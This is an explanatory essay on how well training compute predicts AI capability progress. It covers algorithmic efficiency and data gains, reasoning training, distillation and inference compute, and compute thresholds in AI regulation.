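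Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reduced this problem by comparing models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They used the Chinchilla formula to convert each model's compute into its balanced equivalent. Within a family, ten times the balanced compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. At this rate, a hundredfold increase in compute would extend a one-hour time horizon to about 8 hours, compared with about 24 hours at the blog post's rate.

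Better methods probably explain most of the difference between 2.8 and 5, but the two estimates aren't fully comparable. The blog post used unadjusted compute. Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and they measured the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does. They also saw signs that the gains level off at the largest sizes.

The blog post also found that the time horizon correlates more closely with release date than with compute. Release date is a proxy for everything that improves over time, including algorithms, data and later training. One commenter suggested that the choice of models weakened the link with compute, since METR mostly tests frontier models. A wider range of sizes would probably show a stronger link.

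Whitfill and colleagues go further and argue that the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's projections of its computing budget, they estimate that AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. Besides the correlation, their conclusion depends on the assumptions that progress in algorithms requires compute for experiments and that extra research labour, even from AI systems, could not replace that compute.

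### Models of late 2025 and 2026

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked how high a score developers can reach, after all later training, from a base model trained with a given amount of pre-training compute. They used several thousand leaderboard entries and tested about 2,400 more open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The data include models released up to March 2026.

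Researchers estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed at each level of training compute. For a base model trained with 10^24 FLOP, this practical limit was 83% on an instruction-following test, 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA. The limits rose more consistently with compute than the scores of the base models, some of which did worse than others trained with less compute.

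To test whether the limits change over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to one period's models and checked them against the next period's. On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the share of new models above the limit stayed within two percentage points of the expected 2%. The leaderboard limits also held for most newly tested models. The main exception was mathematics, where new models, mostly those with the most compute, kept exceeding the old limit.

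These results support compute as a guide to what is possible on some kinds of task, but knowing the compute helped less than one would expect from the smooth curves. When Zhang and colleagues predicted the next period's limits without compute data, their error was only about a quarter larger. They also counted only the compute for pre-training the base model, so they can't tell whether models improved at mathematics because of better methods or because developers used more compute in later training.

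Model size alone is a much less stable guide to capability. Between the start and end of the data, the practical limit on scores for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this rise may come from longer training, since developers now train models of this size on far more text.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning training have gained only 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Frontier training compute grew steadily, so it can't by itself explain why progress sped up. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When the researchers included those models, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though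 training compute remained the largest factor.

### Other things that rise with compute

Companies that can afford larger training runs can also hire better researchers, buy better data and run more experiments. The developer terms in the 809-model study remove advantages that a company had throughout the period, but not those that grew with its budget. If OpenAI trained a later model with ten times the compute and also had better data by then, the estimated effect of compute would include some of the improvement from the data. Much of the work on data and experiments also uses compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports that final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on research and development compute.

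Random errors in the compute figures have the opposite effect. If some models' compute looks too high and others' too low, the same differences in performance are spread over a wider apparent range of compute. This flattens the fitted slope and tends to hide the effect of compute. The comparisons within Llama families suggest that confounding, which tends to exaggerate that effect, is the larger problem, but there are too few models to be sure.

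Some of the errors are systematic. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of total training compute when legislators drafted the European Union's AI Act, but developers now also use significant compute to train models to reason and to generate synthetic data. A 6ND estimate of pre-training compute therefore misses a larger share of the total for newer models than for older ones, which makes the newer models look more efficient than they are.

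Missing data is a further problem, because companies tend to keep the training compute of their best models secret. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), only 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023 had a known compute figure. According to a reply under Epoch AI's launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Researchers can leave these models out and lose much of the frontier, or include them using guesses that may be wrong by a factor of ten. If those guesses are based on how well a model performs, comparing compute with performance also becomes circular.

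None of these studies directly tests the claim that compute tracks progress better than any other single input. Mertens and colleagues compare compute with release period and developer, but not with parameters, training tokens or money. A proper test would use each input separately to predict the same models' scores, then check the predictions on later models. The 809-model data set already includes parameters and tokens for most of its models, so researchers could do much of this without collecting new data.

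## How much of the progress came from algorithms and data

Two models trained with the same compute can perform very differently, so compute can't fully explain progress. Better algorithms and better data are the main other explanations. Researchers usually measure both by the compute they save. If a new method needs half as much compute as an old one to reach the same performance, it has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all such gains since a reference date, which gives the compute that the same result would have taken with the methods of that date.

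### A 44-fold gain in image recognition

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, asked how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the ImageNet winner of 2012. They trained these networks, mostly from public code, until each one was as accurate as AlexNet. AlexNet had gone through the training images 90 times. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, needed only 4 passes, about 22 times fewer, and each pass took half as many operations:

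22 × 2 = 44

The compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy halved about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient.

Hernandez and Brown then estimated effective compute. OpenAI had found that the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and the most efficient network of 2018 had a gain of 25 over AlexNet:

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

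On a logarithmic scale, compute contributed about four fifths of this growth and algorithms one fifth. This estimate assumes that a gain measured at AlexNet's level of performance also applies to the much larger systems of 2018, such as AlphaZero, and Hernandez and Brown call the estimate speculative.

The 44-fold figure also depends on how it was measured. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient.

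The chosen level of performance can matter even more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that the compute needed for 60% accuracy with a single guess halved every 7.7 months. For 88% accuracy, close to the best result of the time, it halved every 0.67 months. That rate implies an implausible gain of about 250,000-fold in a year.

Hernandez and Brown think that 44 is probably too low because their count starts with AlexNet. It leaves out AlexNet's own improvement over earlier methods, which would have needed an enormous amount of compute to match AlexNet's performance.

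### The 22,000-fold estimate for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead of retraining old models. They collected published results and some of their own for 231 language models, tested on Wikipedia articles and a standard collection of news text. They then took the Chinchilla formula and let each parameter and each token count for more every year:

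Effective N = N × e^(g × years)

Effective D = D × e^(h × years)

The best-fitting values of g and h imply that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Combining their best-fitting formulas and extrapolating from 2014 to 2023 gives an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute contributed 58% of that growth. Gundlach and colleagues, who start the period in 2012, estimate that compute grew about ten-million-fold, which would raise its share to 62%.

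Small differences in the halving time compound into large differences in the total gain over nine years. A halving time of 8.4 months gives a gain of about 7,400, while one of about 7.5 months gives 22,000. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to gains of about 190 and 17 million. Ho and colleagues warn that they never observed a gain of even 10,000 between two actual models.

They also divided the credit for performance gains directly, using the averaging method that Mertens and colleagues later applied to 809 models. Scale explained 60 to 95% of the improvement and algorithms 5 to 40%. Between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, for example, scale accounted for about 93%. That includes 36 percentage points from training on more text, which someone who treats data as a separate input might not credit to compute.

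The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year, which Whitfill examines in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). If the companies with the largest datasets also have the best methods, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to data and understates algorithmic progress. However, the fitted effect of data is much weaker than in controlled experiments, which suggests that the fit overstates algorithmic progress instead. A first correction implies that the estimated rate of progress is about nine times too high.

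Dividing the rate by nine would reduce a 22,000-fold gain to about threefold, because the rate compounds. Threefold is probably too low, since Gundlach and colleagues measured a larger gain even in very small models.

### Later estimates

In February 2026, Anson Ho compared the available estimates in an essay for Epoch AI. One comes from Aaron Scher, and another from the 2025 paper by Ho and others that introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. All the estimates mainly reflect pre-training.

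| Estimate | Yearly gain | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, with updated data | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

Some of these estimates come from fitted formulas. Others track the least compute used to reach a given performance, which requires fewer assumptions but often leaves only a handful of models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or more than 200-million-fold, in a year.

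Ho's own best guess is that the compute needed for a given performance falls tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. Post-training is particularly hard to estimate because companies publish little about the compute it uses. According to Ho, early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page compares this improvement, at least on some benchmarks, to the one from the transformer.

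OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU. From this single comparison, Ho calculates a more modest gain of two- to fivefold a year. Fast progress therefore seems likely, but no particular rate is well established.

Ho finds the high rates puzzling. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be nearly a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. But both are transformers, and the differences in their design don't seem large enough to explain such a gain.

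### Testing the methods

To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues replaced one part at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same loss. Among the changes to how the network reads its input, a newer way of representing word order saved the most compute, reducing the amount needed by a factor of 1.44. Moving the step that keeps numbers in a stable range earlier in each layer reduced it by a factor of 1.87, while simplifying that step gave a factor of only 1.09. A better procedure for adjusting the parameters gave a factor of 1.67. Changes to the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference.

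Multiplying all the individual gains, including the change from LSTMs to transformers, gives a 21.7-fold gain. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer with an LSTM directly, the gain was only 7.9-fold. One explanation is that an old part can do worse in a modern network than in the one it came from, so replacing one part at a time exaggerates each improvement's contribution.

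The larger gains appeared when they varied the scale of training. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and subtracted 1.9 from the loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2/C^0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7/C^0.067

The transformer's larger exponent explains why its advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the loss fell. By these formulas, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The extrapolated advantage is 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer. Hernandez and Brown had calculated a similar gain, 61-fold, for machine translation between 2014 and 2017. The statistical estimate by Ho and colleagues is much lower, at 7.2-fold, but its confidence interval extends to 46-fold.

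Switching from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's also matters more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan. They then combined these gains with the others at a typical compute level for 2023, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
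|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized as Kaplan advised | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's model sizes to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale therefore make up 88% of the total gain. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small improvements might explain the remaining gap to 22,000, a factor of 6.5.

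This reconstruction depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and, by the 6ND rule, took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train. The 2023 level is about 65,000 times higher. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the measured results at 10^16 FLOP held fixed. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of over 20,000, partly because it extrapolated further, to 10^23 FLOP.

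The LSTM's slope is the most doubtful part. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published little about scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. A single LSTM run at 10^20 FLOP would be a useful check. If the fitted formulas are right, a transformer should match it with about a hundredth as much compute.

Other evidence supports the broader conclusion that the most important improvements depend on scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) tested three improvements that help at every size on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and found a combined gain of about 3.5x. Published estimates for the transformer at large scale range from 10x to 50x. Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated the role of scale, since they assumed a fixed gain of 2x for mixtures of experts. Forethought's *Notes on Implications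 of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found gains of 7x and 20x, both growing with compute.

### When better algorithms are a return on compute

If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, a single invention can look like many years of discoveries. Suppose researchers had invented nothing after the transformer and mixtures of experts, while developers kept increasing their compute about fourfold a year. According to Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms would still seem to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. Measured against ordinary transformers, the gain would stay twofold, so the rate of progress would be zero. The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which old method researchers compare against.

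The gain from algorithms also depends on how much compute a developer has. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would predict. Using the paper's earlier figures, Forethought calculates that compute requirements would have halved every 13 months for a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP, compared with every 7 months for one who scaled up.

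Much of what earlier studies called algorithmic progress may thus have come from increased compute. This strengthens the case for using training compute as a measure of progress, because part of the gain from better methods appears only when compute grows. But the gain also required better methods. By the same extrapolation, developers who kept using LSTMs would have needed hundreds of times more compute to match the models of 2023. There is no single way to divide the gain between the transformer and the added compute, because each made the other more valuable.

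The comparison between LSTMs and transformers shows that some general methods use compute much better than others, so finding a better one is also very valuable. The result has less to do with the bitter lesson than it may seem, because both architectures are general learning methods and nobody wrote rules of grammar into either.

### Patel's case for data

The 22,000-fold estimate doesn't distinguish between better methods and better training text, because both let a model reach the same performance with less compute. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all progress that compute doesn't explain. Ho agrees that data probably played a large part. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now they process the text heavily and generate some of it with other models. But Ho notes that some studies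 still found very fast progress after trying to exclude models trained on generated text.

In June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued more broadly in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that models have hardly become better at learning from a given amount of data. He attributes their improvement to more and better data, particularly work by human experts. For example, companies hire lawyers to write realistic securities filings and management consultants to write market research. Patel estimates that teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who produce examples, explain their reasoning and write the standards for marking the model's answers.

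Patel thinks larger models can't make up for missing data. By the Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data to reach the same loss, whereas people learn from thousands to millions of times less data.

Patel also counts reinforcement learning as a way of making data, since the model learns from its own successful attempts. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds, which expert examples help it do. In his account, developers turn compute into data, so the two are not really competing explanations for progress.

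Patel's main evidence is how fast other developers catch up. Epoch AI found that open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Patel argues that competitors can collect a model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but can't copy its training settings or design details that way. If those were the main source of progress, he reasons, catching up should take longer.

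But any improvement that spreads quickly would produce a short lag between the leader and its competitors. If the compute needed for a given performance falls tenfold a year, it falls by a factor of 2.2 in four months. A competitor that learned the same methods could then match the leader's four-month-old model with less than half the compute, even without copying data. Methods do spread, because developers publish them and researchers change employers. Even when a competitor copies answers, the copying explains only the competitor's improvement, because the leader had no better model to copy from.

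Spending is better evidence that expert data matter. According to Ho, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and Surge AI, which supplies such data, had more than $1 billion in revenue. Companies that pay this much must consider the data useful, but the amounts don't show how much compute the data save.

If progress comes mainly from expert data, a shortage of that data could slow it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that companies would need millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It predicts that such shortages will slow progress but not stop it from accelerating.

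### Measured gains from better text

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which Patel and Han published in September 2026, directly compared the effects of data and methods. They took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different pairings of recipe and collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The oldest collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The developers of the newest had used a classifier to select text likely to improve a model. Patel and Han compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss, because losses on different texts aren't comparable.

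At 10^19 FLOP, the newer text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the newer recipes a gain of 3.7. These multiply to 44, but when Patel and Han changed both at once, they found a gain of only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, because the gains overlap, as they do for the parts of a transformer.

Because the gains from data and newer recipes overlap, data's share of the 15-fold improvement depends on which gain is counted first, though it is more than half either way. If the full 12-fold gain from data is counted first, the recipes add only a factor of 1.25, and data account for about 92% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. If the 3.7-fold gain from the recipes is counted first, data add a factor of about 4 and account for 52%.

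The advantage of better text may also shrink with scale. Small models have little capacity, so they gain more from careful selection. A larger model can learn from mediocre text without losing much, and selecting too strictly forces its developers to repeat the same text many times. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, choosing text by quality would be another case where human effort helps at first but later hinders progress. Evidence from larger runs is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another, though the researchers who ran it claimed a 10-fold gain for their own new collection.

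These experiments provide little evidence about Patel's argument from June. He and Han compared different selections of web text, mostly from the same source, and didn't test text by paid experts, generated text or reinforcement learning. They also point out that newer recipes may have mattered most by making large training runs possible. For example, a method that keeps a run on thousands of chips from failing saves no compute in a small experiment.

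### Inputs that grow together

Ho and colleagues describe a 2020 study from another field that separated the effects of software and hardware more cleanly. The study compared modern programs for solving logical puzzles, run on computers from 1999, with old programs run on modern computers. Both combinations solved about the same number of puzzles, so software and hardware had contributed about equally.

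Language models don't have a full set of such comparisons. Researchers can run modern methods with old compute budgets in small experiments, but nobody has trained an LSTM with the compute of a frontier model. The historical record can't substitute for the missing comparisons, because developers introduced better methods while increasing compute and data. Hernandez and Brown report that private investment in AI startups also rose, from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, which paid for researchers as well as chips.

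Finding better algorithms also takes compute. Researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one. Whitfill and colleagues describe this with an equation from the economics of innovation. In the long run, it gives:

Growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute

Here λ sets how much research speeds up with more experiments, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year. The growth rates are logarithmic, so if the growth rate of experimental compute halved, the yearly improvement would fall to the square root of 3.5, or about 1.9-fold.

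In this model, all progress in algorithms ultimately comes from compute, but only because the model leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues also give a version in which research labour matters. It is hard to tell from past data which version is right, because companies increased their staff and compute together.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, doubts that experiments have to be so large. According to Josephson, Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer experiments now come close to the size of the largest runs. Josephson replies that an experiment on hundreds of modern chips is small only by the standards of a leading company, and few other researchers could afford one.

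Even for a single model such as DeepSeek-V3, it is hard to separate the contribution of algorithms from that of compute. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Josephson attributes DeepSeek's efficiency to better algorithms, but adds that the most important ones work best at large scale. The 2.8 million hours also exclude the experiments DeepSeek needed to develop its algorithms.

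## Where counting training compute misleads

The usual figure for training compute leaves out more than DeepSeek's experiments. It was nearly complete when pre-training took almost all of the compute, but developers have since learned to improve a base model a great deal with little extra training, and they increasingly use one model to train another. Many models also give better answers when they use more compute on each question. So two models with the same counted compute can now differ for reasons that hardly existed when Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula.

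### Reasoning training

In October 2025, researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason at length before answering. At its highest effort setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on MATH Level 5, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. The researchers estimated that the reasoning training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. The estimate is a best guess, because OpenAI hasn't published the compute for either model and outsiders can't be sure that o1 was built from GPT-4o.

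In Denain's plot of released models, GPQA scores rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, so a 10% increase would normally add about half a point (12 × log₁₀(1.1)). At that rate, o1's gain of 29 points would take about 260 times the compute. However, o1 also computes for longer on each question, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero makes a cleaner comparison because DeepSeek published the base model it started from. According to Epoch AI, 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, from 10% to 71%. Epoch AI estimates that this stage used a fifth as much compute as pre-training, whereas Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75%, so estimates can differ fivefold even for a developer that publishes a lot. By either estimate, reinforcement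 learning added at most 20% to the compute count but raised the share of problems solved sevenfold.

The effect of reasoning training depends on the base model and the task, so multiplying compute by a fixed number to account for it would overstate the effect for some models and understate it for others. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, models with more pre-training also improved faster during reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics barely helped with programming.

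### Training one model with another

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, which is usually larger. The teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token, whereas ordinary pre-training shows a model only the token that came next. The student therefore gets more information from each example and needs less training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, Google's language model BERT, with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT required.

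In a larger example with invented numbers, the teacher is the earlier model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The student has 8 billion parameters and trains on 2 trillion tokens. The teacher also processes those tokens, but only in the forward pass.

| Work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Running the teacher for the student | 2 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) | 2.8 × 10^23 |
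| Training the student | 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) | 9.6 × 10^22 |

The student's own run accounts for 1.4% of the total compute. If we leave out the teacher's training because the teacher already existed, the share is 26%. If we instead divide the teacher's training compute equally among ten students, the share is about 10%. The share depends on how much of the teacher's training compute we assign to the student, which is an accounting choice.

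Developers also train models on text that other models have written. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget, though Epoch AI regards phi-4 as a fairly extreme case. GPT-4o helped to produce the text, but phi-4's count doesn't include the compute used to train GPT-4o. Kimi K2's developers, in China, had models write entire practice environments, including the tools, the tasks and the rules for marking.

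Reinforcement learning can require yet another model. A short program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, but judging a proof or an essay usually takes a reward model. Developers train this model separately to score answers, and they might generate millions of answers in the process. OpenAI's researchers partly credited reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the usual count of training compute excludes these models.

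Epoch AI's estimates of training compute include both pre-training and post-training but exclude side work such as generating data. If the side work has grown faster than the main runs, its estimate of fivefold yearly growth is too low.

### Spending more on an answer

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of test results for OpenAI's 2026 flagship model, lists scores at five effort settings, which control how much the model computes before it answers. On an index combining tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, Astra scores 43 at the lowest setting, 52 at medium, 55 at the next two and 57 at the highest. All five scores come from one trained model, so differences in training compute can't explain any of the 14-point range.

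Tools can have a similar effect. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a Claude model far better at programming by connecting it to other software, without extra training. The searchable log in Fox and colleagues' NetHack experiments helped in the same way.

Researchers can partly solve this problem by giving every model the same tools and the same budget for each answer. But the models' ranking may depend on the budget chosen, since one model may be better at quick answers and another at long ones. A curve of performance against inference compute describes a model more fully than a single score does. It also makes it harder to test whether training compute measures progress, because if two models' curves cross, there is no single ranking for training compute to predict.

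### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had used roughly a hundred times as much training compute for each new generation of GPT as for the last. To continue the pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* on the AI news site Transformer. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. GPT-5 still did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

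Epoch AI explains the decision mainly by cost. As a rough illustration, it supposes that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning methods, $2 million of post-training could give the same performance after only $20 million of pre-training. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million, about a ninth as much.

OpenAI could also have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, which might have produced an even better model, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Larger models take longer to experiment on, and good training problems for the new methods were scarce. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. This account is an outsider's reconstruction,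 though it fits the order in which the models appeared.

Pre-training still worked, but reasoning training achieved more for less money. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to the scores of eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, scored at or above the level that the trend predicted.

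GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best-performing models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Compute for the largest models was growing about fivefold a year, which compounds to about 56-fold over the same period. Some of the largest, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller rivals. A graph of the largest training runs is therefore a poor guide to how much compute the best models of those years used.

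Epoch AI expects the exception to be temporary. By one estimate, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it equals pre-training compute after eight months. Further gains from scaling up reasoning training then require a substantial increase in total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

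### What is known about the models of 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, could have been a test of this prediction, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed its parameter count, so outsiders can't apply the 6ND rule. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, without separating their contributions.

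Most public figures for 2026 describe companies, not models. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* says OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time. OpenAI gives this capacity as electrical power, which grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to run the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips.

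Such totals give only a loose upper limit on the training compute of any one model. Suppose OpenAI had used all those chips for a single run of 100 days, at 40% of a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. The run would have taken about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, twelve times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A run on a tenth of the chips would have taken 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and nobody could tell from the power figure which run had taken place.

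Estimates for single runs are uncertain too. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The low figures multiply to 3.6 million chip-days and the high ones to 16.5 million, or about 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP at the same speed and utilisation. The forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* gives a similar figure, 100 to 200 times the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP of DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model from May 2025.

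To find undisclosed large models from lesser-known developers, Epoch AI looked for benchmark scores that matched those of models known to have used more than 10^25 FLOP. This is a reasonable way to list candidates, but it could include an unusually efficient small model and would miss a large model with poor scores.

### The legal thresholds

Laws that rely on compute must set a threshold before these uncertainties are resolved. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. The developer can argue that its model does not pose serious risks, and the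 Commission can apply the duties to a model below the threshold based on other criteria, such as its number of users.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls, used the same threshold, but the Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. California then adopted the threshold in a law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Under SB 53, the total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

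Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but only as a first filter. In their account, compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, so compute is a very crude proxy for risk. They therefore want regulators to use compute to decide which models to examine, and the results of the examination to decide what safety measures to require. The European Union's Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their risks, though some may turn out to be harmless.

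Training compute can work as a regulatory filter even when it ranks models' capabilities incorrectly, because a filter only has to catch most of the models that need examining without catching too many others. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 probably both used more than 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, so a regulator would examine both even though their compute ranks them in the wrong order. But the filter would miss DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a strong reasoning model. The 6ND rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for its base model, and adding a fifth for reinforcement learning brings the total to about 4 × 10^24, or 40% of the threshold. The European Commission would have to identify the model in some other way.

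Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that regulators should count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and at most about 14% in the language models they knew of. They also thought that work after pre-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. Epoch AI reports that R1-Zero's later training used a fifth as much compute as its pre-training, which exceeds their maximum, and GPT-5 weakens their second argument. Their suggestion of a safety margin holds up better, since lowering the threshold tenfold to allow for future improvements would have brought R1-Zero within its scope.

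#### Hooker's criticism

Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, thinks the thresholds are likely to fail even as filters. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work, and that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She also complains that the laws don't justify choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. The thresholds also treat two models trained with the same compute as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training.

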